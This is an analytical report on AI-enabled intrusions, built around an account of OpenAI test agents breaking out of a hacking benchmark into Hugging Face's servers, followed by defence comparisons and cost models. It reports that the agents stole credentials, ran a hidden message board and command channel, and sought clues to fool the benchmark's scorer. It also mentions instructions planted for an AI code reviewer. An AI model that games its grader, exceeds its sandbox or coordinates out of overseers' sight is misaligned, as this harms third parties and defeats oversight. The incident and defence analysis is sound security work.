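| Friday 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share the 14 users' credentials |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals its internal files |
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| Sunday 12 July, around midnight | Agents obtain an administrator's view of one cluster |
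| Sunday 12 July, 16:18 | Agents collect database passwords and dozens of API keys |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in the log |

Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and a replay page of the same title that counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face says the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The log also covers two earlier days of preparation on other people's machines. Over the full four and a half days, the agents averaged about 163 actions an hour, or fewer than three a minute. One fast agent could keep up that pace, although the log contains only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

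OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories.

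Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, and found that the company's published software packages were clean. The agents changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a release. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI also lists private files from CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. It is unclear whether Hugging Face counted these among the five datasets.

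### When the alarms rang

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by connecting several security alerts, which it sorts with a language model. In its disclosure of Thursday 16 July, the company said it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, people recognised the attack about two days after the server first exposed its credentials. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some signals had gone unanswered over the weekend.

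OpenAI had received warnings even earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity made the package service unavailable. Responders rebuilt the service after discovering that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

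The alarms had worked, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight, because it expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it published its disclosure. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its investigation. The two companies therefore connected their cases on 20 July,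 a week after the last recorded action. If the attacker had been a criminal, nobody would have called Hugging Face to compare credentials.

### Cutting off access and rebuilding

The log ends after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run.

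Closing the original flaws would not have been enough to stop the agents, because they had installed a program on captured servers that checked every five seconds for new instructions. They posted the instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, so blocking connections to unfamiliar outside addresses would not have stopped the program from receiving them.

The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face cut it off. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including all the main coordinators they identified, had stopped running around the start of 12 July. The researchers don't know why. The remaining agents still collected credentials and source code over the following day. This makes it hard to judge how Hugging Face would have coped if all 700 agents had continued.

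### AI in the investigation

Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the attackers' action log. The agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The investigators first tried leading models hosted by outside companies. They had to send the models large amounts of real attack code to analyse the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that the model helped decipher most of the agents' encrypted material.

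Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI then gave them a version without the filters. They used about $400,000 worth of API credits in six days. One of their analysis agents missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers could not check everything by hand and expect other errors remain. Hugging Face could compare its reconstruction with its platform's own logs, which should have caught some errors of this kind.

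### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) gives the same explanation and quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the correct flag for any task. But the ExploitGym paper led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw to get the flag. They hoped records of other ExploitGym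 runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer made that check.

Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence on motive because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Still, different agents may have had different aims, and a stolen solution could also have helped an agent work out what the scorer would accept.

The break-in gave the agents wide access to Hugging Face's systems, and the company says they reached the solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July the agents had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to defeat, so the flags they had worked out at the beginning would have passed the test without the break-in.

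### What a small attacker could copy

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy. Once they could run code, they relied heavily on exposed service credentials. The security company Elastic says its existing detection rules look for the kinds of behaviour seen in this attack. However, Elastic sells those rules and matched them to the attack afterwards, so this does not show that anyone would have responded to the alerts on a Saturday. A small attacker could use the same techniques, but would first have to find flaws like the ones in Hugging Face's dataset processing.

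A human attacker would have found some of the work easier, because they could have signed up for a Hugging Face account. OpenAI has seen no sign that its agents managed to create accounts, which is why they depended on other users' credentials. A human would also have looked through the API keys and source code for something to sell, whereas the agents were looking for clues about a test.

There is less evidence about what GPT-5.6 Sol, the model customers can buy, could have done without the internal model. One of its agents reproduced the command-running attack after another agent developed it. That gave it temporary credentials for one machine, but the cluster blocked its attempts to look beyond that machine or read stored secrets. Other GPT-5.6 Sol agents read protected data using credentials they did not have to find themselves. Only about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison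 with the internal model is too uneven to show that it could not have gone further.

### What the attack might cost to buy

OpenAI has not published the cost of the agents' work, but other published figures allow a rough estimate:

cost = number of agents × tokens per agent × price per token

The estimates are based on 700 agents, the number that joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues say transcripts were often "many millions of tokens" long, so the low estimate uses 10 million tokens per agent. The high estimate uses 100 million, partly because providers charge again when an agent rereads earlier text. The prices come from AISI's cyber range tests, where 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's internal model has no public price, so the last column uses an assumed price of five times that of Opus 4.5.

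| Tokens per agent | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Five times the Opus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $3,200 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 100 million | $32,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |

Only the two cheapest cases fit within the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 operation, and none fits within the OC1 budget. The table assumes that the cheaper models could carry out the attack, which nobody has shown, and it leaves out the cost of servers, preparation and failed campaigns.

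An attacker might need more or fewer than 700 agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and the 700 attackers emerged from that group. If an attacker had to pay for 20,000 agents to get the same discoveries, the lower estimate for Opus 4.5 would be $170,000. But a deliberate attacker could direct every agent to attack Hugging Face from the start, and a few agents made the most important discoveries. One found the users' credentials and the flaw that exposed the server's files, and another was the first to run commands. If twenty agents were enough to find the same flaws, and each used 100 million tokens, they would cost $1,700 at the Opus price.

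These sums are ordinary inside an AI company. Gear Live (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher using coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on tokens, and the 90th percentile was spending more than $7,000. Over four and a half days, those rates come to more than $2,700 and $31,500.

### Which advantages a small attacker lacks, and for how long

The model is the hardest part to obtain. OpenAI has withdrawn its internal model, even from its own researchers. It sells GPT-5.6 Sol with filters that Wijk and colleagues think would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI also found that its normal product instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. That result concerns agents that stray from an assigned task, so it does not show how well the instructions would work against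 a customer who tries to bypass them to carry out an attack.

An attacker could instead wait for an open-weight model. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one with the abilities used in July would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. The wait would probably be longer, because AISI measured the gap from the release of closed models, and the model used in July was never released. OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and an open-weight model with similar scores on short hacking tasks might not do the same.

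How many agents an attacker can run depends mainly on money. Attackers can already coordinate them for free with Cairn, the platform used in the attacks on online shops, which gives agents a shared board. Wijk and colleagues saw OpenAI's agents duplicate each other's work and sometimes come into conflict, so a small team of agents might waste less effort.

Computing power could remain an obstacle for longer. The estimate implies between 1 million and 11 million tokens a minute over four and a half days. Wijk and colleagues began with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, which OpenAI later raised to 400 million, but a new customer would probably get far less. Hundreds of hacking sessions on one account would also attract attention. An attacker could avoid that by running an open-weight model privately, but would need enough chips to serve all the agents at once.

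Falling prices will gradually reduce this obstacle, and theft can remove it sooner. Within hours, the stolen keys behind the $60 subscription service had run up charges of more than three times the highest figure in the table.

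## What stopped or limited the attackers

The table sets out how each victim's defences performed. "Unknown" means that nobody has published the answer.

| Case | Opening | Time to detection | Time to containment | Measure that held or would have held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with stolen agents | flaws in services open to the internet | unknown | unknown; still on one developer's machine after 14 days | would probably have helped: fewer open services |
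| Cairn campaign | flaws in public websites; at one company, an open control panel | unknown | unknown | would have held at that company: closing the panel |
| FortiGate campaign | login pages open to the internet, reused passwords | unknown | unknown | held at stronger targets: patched services, closed connections |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Ray dashboards open to the internet | unknown | unknown | would have held: closing the dashboards |
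| AWS account | permanent keys in public storage, excessive permissions | unknown | 1 hour 51 minutes | would have held: temporary credentials, narrow permissions |
| Company whose keys supplied the $60 service | stolen keys | unknown | unknown; the recorded use lasted under eight hours | would have limited the bill: a spending limit |
| McKinsey's Lilli | API endpoint without a login | one day, through the tester's email | one more day | would have held: a login on every endpoint |
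| Ambient Code | instructions planted for an AI reviewer | during the review | at once | held: the model's refusal, backed by narrow permissions |
| Trivy | pipeline that ran outsiders' code with the project's credentials | about two days | at least 23 days | would have held: running that code without credentials |
| LiteLLM, March | probably an unpinned scanner with access to publishing credentials | 69 minutes, by a user | 40 minutes or three hours for the packages, by different accounts; months for some stolen keys | would probably have held: a fixed scanner version |
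| LiteLLM, October | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Hugging Face | flaws in dataset processing, exposed credentials | about two days | about two and a half days | held, late: cutting network access |
| Mythos Preview | reportedly a contractor's access | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Detection times are missing for eight of the 13 cases. In two of the other five, an outsider raised the alarm, and at Trivy the attacker left a note on the project's front page. Only Ambient Code and Hugging Face clearly discovered the attack through their own monitoring.

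Most of the openings were services that anyone could reach, keys with no expiry date, programs with more permissions than they needed, and build steps that ran outside code without verifying it. Defenders knew how to deal with all of these before attackers had language models, but the countermeasures have drawbacks, which helps explain why so many victims had not adopted them.

### Closing services and limiting credentials

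When a company closes a service to the internet, a firewall rejects connections from outside and staff reach the service through a private network. An attacker who cannot connect to a Ray dashboard cannot submit a job to it, however good their agent is. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since developers who work from home have to sign in to the private network first. The company also has to look after the device that controls access to that network, and the FortiGate attacker got in through devices of this kind.

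Short-lived credentials limit how long an intruder can use a stolen key. A program proves its identity to an issuing service and receives a token that expires after, for example, an hour. In the AWS case, Brucato and Clark recommend using such temporary credentials, or regularly replacing keys where a company insists on permanent ones. The intruder needed only eight minutes, so an hour would have been enough time to carry out the attack with a working token. But a token left in public storage would almost certainly have expired before the intruder found it.

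This approach takes engineering work, and programs stop running if the issuing service fails. It also does little against an attacker who controls a program that is allowed to request new tokens. Websites issue similar tokens to people after they log in. An Accenture researcher told reporters in August 2026 that hackers have moved from stealing passwords to stealing these tokens, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A thief with a stolen token can skip the password and any second login check until the token expires.

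Narrow permissions limit the damage after a theft. If the function that the AWS intruder rewrote had been allowed only to write to a log, the new code could have done nothing else. Brucato and Clark also recommend restricting who may change a function's code, and keeping fixed versions of it so that an intruder has to make a second change before live systems use the new code. To set narrow permissions, someone has to work out which ones each program needs, and a mistake can break the program, so companies under time pressure tend to grant too many and plan to remove some later.

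### Limits on software, spending and prompts

A company that pins its software versions avoids installing malicious updates automatically, but it also misses automatic security fixes. A developer who had pinned Ray to a version before 2.52.0 would still be open to the browser attack that 2.52.0 fixed. One compromise is to wait a day before installing any new release. That would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM packages of March, which were available for three hours at most. Waiting would not have helped with Trivy's relabelled add-on, which only pinning by fingerprint guards against.

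Spending limits work even if nobody notices the theft. The attacker who supplied the $60 service spent about $125,000 an hour. A limit of $1,000 a day, if the provider enforced it immediately, would have stopped the attacker after:

$1,000 ÷ $125,000 per hour = 0.008 hours = about 29 seconds

The limit would also have stopped the company's own use of the models until the next day. Someone who wanted to shut down a competitor's chatbot could steal a key and use up the budget. An alert without a hard stop avoids this problem, but a person has to read it in time.

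AWS customers can also set organisation-wide rules on which models and machines an account may use. These rules apply whatever permissions the caller has, so they would have blocked the expensive GPU machine even though the intruder had administrator rights on the account. However, they also cause a delay whenever a team wants to try a new model.

Logs of model use record who used which model, and can include the prompts and answers, but they don't prevent an attack by themselves. Brucato and Clark call the use of a model that nobody in the account normally uses "a red flag". The intruder they describe tried nine models, so a simple alert on unfamiliar ones might have revealed the intrusion. But a full log of prompts is another store of confidential text that needs protection, as Lilli's 46.5 million messages did.

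Prompts are safer when they are stored apart from the data that users' requests can change. A company can keep them with the program's code, which the running application can read but not edit. Every change then goes through review, and even a one-sentence correction has to wait for a release. That is reasonable for the main system prompt but would be impractical for the 384,000 assistants that CodeWall says McKinsey's staff had set up.

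### RAND's first two security levels

RAND matched five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to its five levels of attacker. These security levels consist of measures of this kind, and SL2 includes everything in SL1.

| | SL1 | SL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Should probably stop | amateur attempts (OC1) | most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) |
| Logins | a second login check, least privilege | hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
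| Software updates | moderately frequent | frequent |
| Suppliers | a check of software's reputation before use | a review of suppliers' security |
| Testing | internal reviews | external reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
| Incident response | basic | funded for speed, with qualified staff always available |

RAND designed the levels to protect model weights and describes them as benchmarks rather than a complete standard, but most of the measures in the table would protect any company system. Several victims fell short of SL1 at the point where the attacker got in. The FortiGate owners had no multi-factor authentication, and the AWS account gave a routine user far more access than least privilege allows.

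RAND considers SL1 insufficient for reliable security "against all but the most trivial attackers". SL2 consists mostly of applying well-known security measures to every system, and the main concern at that level is a forgotten system left without them. SL2 does not cover insiders, such as a contractor who shares a login.

Neither SL1 nor SL2 would clearly have stopped the attack through Trivy. Trivy was a respected security tool, so it would have passed a reputation check, and a review of its maintainers might have missed one dangerous pipeline setting. It is only at SL3 that RAND adds an inventory of all software and a requirement that suppliers be as secure as the organisation itself.

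### Can an amateur now act like a professional?

If AI lets an OC1 attacker operate like an OC2 attacker, SL1 is too weak for a company that chose it because it feared only amateurs. There is fairly strong evidence that this has happened for known flaws in systems that nobody is actively defending. Sperisen and colleagues point out that an agent now writes and runs the code that script kiddies once had to get from someone more skilled. They consider it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

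Agents also save attackers time. ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Sygnia into one attacker who broke into a global organisation's AWS environment and expanded the attack within 72 hours, then attempted extortion. Work of that complexity would normally take one person several weeks, which is the time RAND allows for an OC2 operation. The comparison is an estimate because nobody timed the same attacker without AI.

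Google's researchers found that TeamPCP had used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. This is better evidence of the group's AI use than its own claims to Forbes. But it doesn't show that the group needed AI, and TeamPCP was not an amateur operation when it began.

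Small attackers are much further from reaching OC3. Agents can do some of the work of its ten professionals, but they don't supply servers, buyers for stolen data or a staff login. An attacker can steal some of these. Even with AI help, the FortiGate attacker moved on when a target's systems were patched.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) lists three obstacles that have kept states' cyber operations from having broad, lasting effects: attackers could not confidently predict an operation's effects, had to follow complicated secrecy rules, and struggled to assemble enough experts. A criminal working alone has no secrecy rules to follow, and agents may supply some of the missing expertise. Predicting what an attack will do to an unfamiliar system remains hard. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for information that turned out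 to be unnecessary.

Companies that watch for misuse are also reconsidering how to grade attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) questions the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates how dangerous they are. Anthropic still counts sophistication when it scores accounts, but it also scores how much the model could enable the harm. Coding agents and direct API access rate highest on that measure, so an amateur can score higher with a coding agent than with a chatbot.

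The number of attempts may matter as much as the level. RAND's experts judged how likely a single operation was to succeed, and RAND warns that the overall chance is higher when many attackers try. If each attempt had a 2% chance and the attempts were independent:

chance that at least one of 100 succeeds = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = about 87%

With ten independent attempts, the chance would be about 18%, but real attempts all meet the same defences. A reader commenting on an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that a defence that stops one script kiddie will stop them all. This is largely true of a closed service or a second login check, but less true over a year, because researchers keep publishing new flaws and each one gives every attacker another chance. More attempts therefore matter most to companies that are slow to install updates.

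### Defences that act without a person

cloudmagazin (2026) compares the eight minutes of the AWS intrusion with a median "dwell time" of 14 days in *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's incident response company Mandiant. Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside before anyone notices. One unusually fast case and a median across many attacks measure different things, but together they suggest that most victims would have noticed such an intruder long after the first eight minutes mattered.

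Even a good on-call engineer may need ten minutes to wake up, log in and understand an alert. Defenses meant to prevent an eight-minute takeover therefore have to be in place beforehand, as narrow permissions, spending limits and closed services are, or act automatically. Automatic responses can cover some of what the existing restrictions miss. If a program that normally only queries models suddenly lists every user in the account, the system can suspend its key. It can also hold any new administrator account until a second person approves it.

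Suspending one key is not always enough. The AWS intruder's setup script was meant to start a publicly accessible notebook server, which lets people run code through a web page. The server would have let the intruder back into the GPU machine even after the company revoked every stolen key. An automatic response would also have to block new machines or isolate them from the network. People can do the slower work later, such as replacing every secret the intruder might have read and checking whether anyone changed a prompt. Hugging Face's attackers took almost 13 hours to get from one server to several clusters, so a person who answered the first serious alert could have made a difference in that case.

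Automatic responses interrupt legitimate work when they are wrong. A rule that checks 20,000 actions a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000 would produce 20 false alarms a day. If each took 15 minutes to investigate, staff would lose five hours a day. Over a year they would see 7,300 false alarms and perhaps one real attack, and they would probably start to ignore the alarms.

A company can decide which responses to automate by comparing costs. It should act automatically when:

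chance that the alarm is real × damage prevented > chance that it is false × cost of the interruption

If suspending a researcher's key costs $500 in lost work and stopping an attack saves $50,000, automatic suspension pays off when at least about 1 in 100 alarms is real. If the key runs a customer service chatbot and an interruption costs $20,000, at least about 29 in 100 alarms must be real. Automation therefore suits responses to rare events, such as the creation of an administrator account, and responses that staff can reverse in minutes.

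RAND lists continuous automated detection of unusual access to model weights only from SL3 upwards. An attacker with OC2 resources who moves as fast as the AWS intruder could finish before the qualified staff required at SL2 open the alert. RAND published the levels in 2024, before agents of this kind were common, and the way SL2 accounts for speed is probably its most outdated part.

### Patching and AI-assisted defence

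Defenders can fix their own software quickly once they know about a flaw. McKinsey, BCG and Bain each did so within two days of hearing from CodeWall. Fixes for third-party software take longer to reach everyone, because each user has to install them. When CISA ordered federal agencies to update Ray, the corrected version had been available for almost nine months.

Patching would also not have helped many of the victims in the table. A patch can't fix a key in public storage or a reused password, and Ray accepted jobs from strangers by design. Faster patching helps most against attacks on published flaws, which Sperisen and colleagues also expect novices to manage first.

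AI may shorten the time it takes to find and fix flaws. The American government's AI Cyber Challenge aimed to find and patch them at "machine speed", according to a congressional briefing cited in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. A patch written in minutes still has to pass tests, and an operator has to install it without breaking a live service.

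Defenders have used AI successfully in individual cases, including at Hugging Face, in the LiteLLM investigation and at Ambient Code. But in the first two cases, the attackers had already gained access, and the reports of what happened come from the defenders. Nobody has run a trial that compares defenders with and without AI against the same live attackers. Existing experiments test only attacks, so they probably make AI seem to favor attackers more than it does.

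### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, gives the clearest version of the theoretical argument. It argues that in several settings, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both attackers and defenders helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defender has not fixed. If both sides search badly, attackers find little. If both search very well, attackers find nearly everything, but the defender has already fixed it. The worst point is in the middle:

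usable flaws = 10 × chance the attacker finds a flaw × (1 − chance the defender has fixed it)

This assumes that every flaw found is also fixed. For a company that runs other people's software, the chance of a fix is the chance that the maker finds the flaw multiplied by the chance that the company installs the update in time.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if the company installs every fix in time | Usable flaws if it installs half in time |
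|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 4.95 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 5.00 |

When attackers and defenders both get better AI, a company that installs every fix eventually has most of the problem solved, but at a company that is slow to install fixes, the number of usable flaws rises to about five and stays there. The figures are invented, but they show how one company could correctly find that AI favours defence while another correctly finds that it favours attack.

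SecurityWeek's Kevin Townsend expects that defenders will never run out of flaws to fix, because new software introduces them as fast as defenders fix old ones. The main reply is that developers can search a program for flaws before they release it, when attackers can't yet see it. Optimists also rely on developers having the source code, choosing when to release it and being able to fix a flaw for every user at once. One reader of Schneier's essay reported spending six months checking his team's code with AI, and expected attacks on it to become much harder, though a single anonymous report proves little.

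In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, from July 2026, Schneier argues that computers have separated what people can do from what they know how to do. Script kiddies could already attack systems they did not understand, and AI extends this to many more people and kinds of harm. He adds that long training usually gives doctors and engineers a code of ethics along with their skills, and that people who get the ability from a machine skip that training.

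He doubts that developers can prevent misuse by restricting their models. He cites unmonitored open-weight models, and points out that a model that can find flaws for defenders to fix can also find them for attackers. He therefore expects more volatility and sees AI-assisted defence as the best answer available. His claim that small open models are "just as good" as the leading closed ones goes too far, since AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking tests. But his argument only requires the gap to be short, and he allows that monitoring might gain "a few months at best".

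The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is more hopeful about defence. In the statement that prompted Schneier's essay, its security agencies said AI could help defenders find flaws earlier, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster. They admitted that most of their advice was decades old. Another reader objected to the idea of an AI arms race and pointed to the agencies' advice to reduce the number of systems attackers can reach. The cases support that reader more than either side of the debate about AI, since the balance between attack and defence for an exposed dashboard depends mainly on whether its owner closes it.

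Software makers are therefore the most likely to gain from AI, at least once they have worked through their old code. The companies that deploy the software may do worse for some years, because AI speeds up the search for their mistakes, which they still have to correct one by one.

### Why small deployers may fare worse

In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader named Clive Robinson argued that a software maker can spread the cost of AI-assisted defence over all its customers, while a customer that has to defend its own systems pays the full cost. He concluded that AI defence would be too slow and expensive for all but the largest users. Open-weight models are getting cheaper, so his conclusion is too pessimistic about the models themselves, but it is more accurate about the staff who have to act on what the models find.

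SL2's requirement that qualified staff are always available shows the difference. A week has 168 hours, so covering it in 40-hour shifts takes:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people

That does not allow for holidays or illness. A large laboratory can easily hire that many people, but a startup with eight employees would need to assign half its staff to the work or pay an outside service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the two lowest levels of their scheme for protecting research know-how impose little operational burden, but they had frontier developers in mind.

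Small companies may also have more of the openings that attackers look for. Startups were among the owners of the exposed Ray servers. *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, a vendor's article for the Cloud Security Alliance, cites a 2025 survey by the security company Tenable. The survey found that 14% of organisations using Amazon's Bedrock had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one store of AI training data. The figure covers organisations of all sizes, so it does not show that small ones leave data exposed more often. The article also cites IBM's finding that 97% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. This would be weak evidence that missing controls lead to breaches if nearly all organisations without breaches lacked them too.

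Regulation could help or harm small deployers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that strict security rules can become a barrier for small firms, while self-regulation is likely to leave standards uneven across the industry. They recommend matching requirements to each organisation's risk and capacity. The paper covers developers of advanced models, but the same trade-off applies to small firms that only deploy them.

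Large companies also have disadvantages in defending themselves. McKinsey had more than 200 endpoints to check, and OpenAI's on-call team misjudged a warning two weeks before the company's agents reached Hugging Face. A small company has fewer systems to protect and can leave much of that work to its suppliers. RAND advises organisations at SL1 to rely on existing security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. A firm of eight people that rents a hosted model, keeps no chat history and enforces a spending limit of $200 a day has little for an intruder to take, even if nobody monitors its systems at night.

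## From getting in to achieving a lasting goal

By the time a company has revoked a stolen key, rebuilt its servers and published a statement, the attacker may already have what they wanted or have lost all chance of getting it, depending on their goal and how quickly the company responded.

### Six goals

People who break into AI systems mostly want one or more of six things.

| Goal | What must still be true after the defender responds | Outcome in the cases |
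|---|---|---|
| Money | the attacker has it and can spend it | ShadowRay: earned, amount unknown. $60 model service: probably earned. Amateur, Cairn and FortiGate attackers: nothing proven |
| Free use of models or computing power | the attacker still has access or can quickly replace it | ShadowRay: kept through two takedowns. AWS intruder: lost within two hours. Mythos Preview group: reportedly still had it when the story appeared |
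| Copied data or model weights | the attacker has a copy that is still useful | TeamPCP: kept credentials, some valid for months. Hugging Face: agents copied code and files but still could not fool the scorer. Weights: no proven theft |
| Disruption | the harm outlasts the repair, or came when it mattered | ShadowRay: stopped some victims' work as a side effect. Trivy: deleted releases, motive unclear |
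| Hidden changes | nobody has noticed, or people have already acted on the result | Lilli: possible, not attempted. Ambient Code: refused. LiteLLM: discovered within hours |
| Publicity | people know about the attack | CodeWall: achieved |

Stolen money can be hard for attackers to keep. A bank may reverse a fraudulent transfer, but usually nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. This may be why one Cairn user tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries the Reuters report, reports the attempt but does not say that it worked.

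A thief keeps copied data, but it can lose its value. A stolen password is worthless once the owner changes it, while a plan to buy a competitor stays sensitive until the deal is public. The Cairn operators' open control panels contained hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets. iXBT reports that a scanner confirmed 11% of them as valid. The true share may be higher, because such scanners can test only some kinds of secret.

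Hidden changes are the easiest goal for a defender to thwart, because the attacker usually needs them to go unnoticed for weeks. Defenders have the most trouble preventing publicity, since the victim's statement about the attack adds to it. CodeWall's test of McKinsey's chatbot made news around the world, and CodeWall launched seven months later with $4 million in funding, though nobody has shown how much the publicity helped.

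### When an intrusion pays

For an attacker who wants money, a simple model shows when breaking in is worth the trouble:

profit per attempt = p × (q × V − m) − c

In this formula, p is the chance that an attempt gains access, and q is the chance that an attacker who has gained access can then achieve the goal. V is what the goal is worth to the attacker, m is the cost of human work on each successful intrusion, and c is the cost of each attempt, successful or not.

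The Cairn campaign against online shops provides estimates of c and p. NorForge's researcher put the cost of tokens at about $5,000 for some 1,200 sites, of which the agents broke into about 100:

c = $5,000 ÷ 1,200 = about $4.17

p = 100 ÷ 1,200 = about 8.3%

c ÷ p = about $50 per successful intrusion

Nobody has published the other figures, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that a shop is worth $5,000 to the operator if everything works, and that the operator spends an hour on each hacked site, at a cost of $40. The operator breaks even when:

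q = ($40 + $50) ÷ $5,000 = 1.8%

The operator therefore has to make money from at least two of the 100 hacked shops. With only one, the campaign loses $4,000, and with five it makes $16,000. The result depends on what the operator does with a shop after breaking in, which researchers watching the break-ins could hardly see.

The operator could also sell the access. DNV's *Nordic Watch Threat Insights* (2025) describes a hacker who asked at least $500 for administrator access to an online shop in Sweden. With V at $500 and the same costs, the operator would have to sell access to 18 of the 100 shops. This estimate may be optimistic, because $500 was an asking price and the Cairn agents may have gained less than administrator access. Many more hacked shops on the market would also push the price down.

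Once attempts are cheap, the attacker's own time matters more than the price of the model. A 90% fall in token costs would cut c ÷ p from $50 to $5 but only halve the break-even value of q, from 1.8% to 0.9%, because the operator would still put $40 of work into each site. If the work took ten hours, q would have to reach 9% to break even at the original token price.

The model leaves out the time needed to learn the tools and the risk of arrest. It also treats all targets alike, although one hacked payment system might be worth more than 99 product pages.

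### What AI changes after the break-in

AI has clearly reduced c. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) reports that in tests by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, agents completed advanced hacking challenges for less than $50 in model costs. People would typically charge close to $100,000 for the same work. Criminals rarely pay professional rates, so the comparison exaggerates their saving, but the saving would still be large if human work cost a tenth as much. AI can also raise p, as it did in RAND's retest, where an agent solved challenges that people with chatbots had almost always failed.

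The evidence on m is mixed. In *AI as tradecraft*, a 2026 report on how attackers use AI, Microsoft found that for many uses AI speeds up the work while people still choose the objectives and targets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed an AI agent through Telegram. The agent looked for targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from flaws that the attacker exploited by hand.

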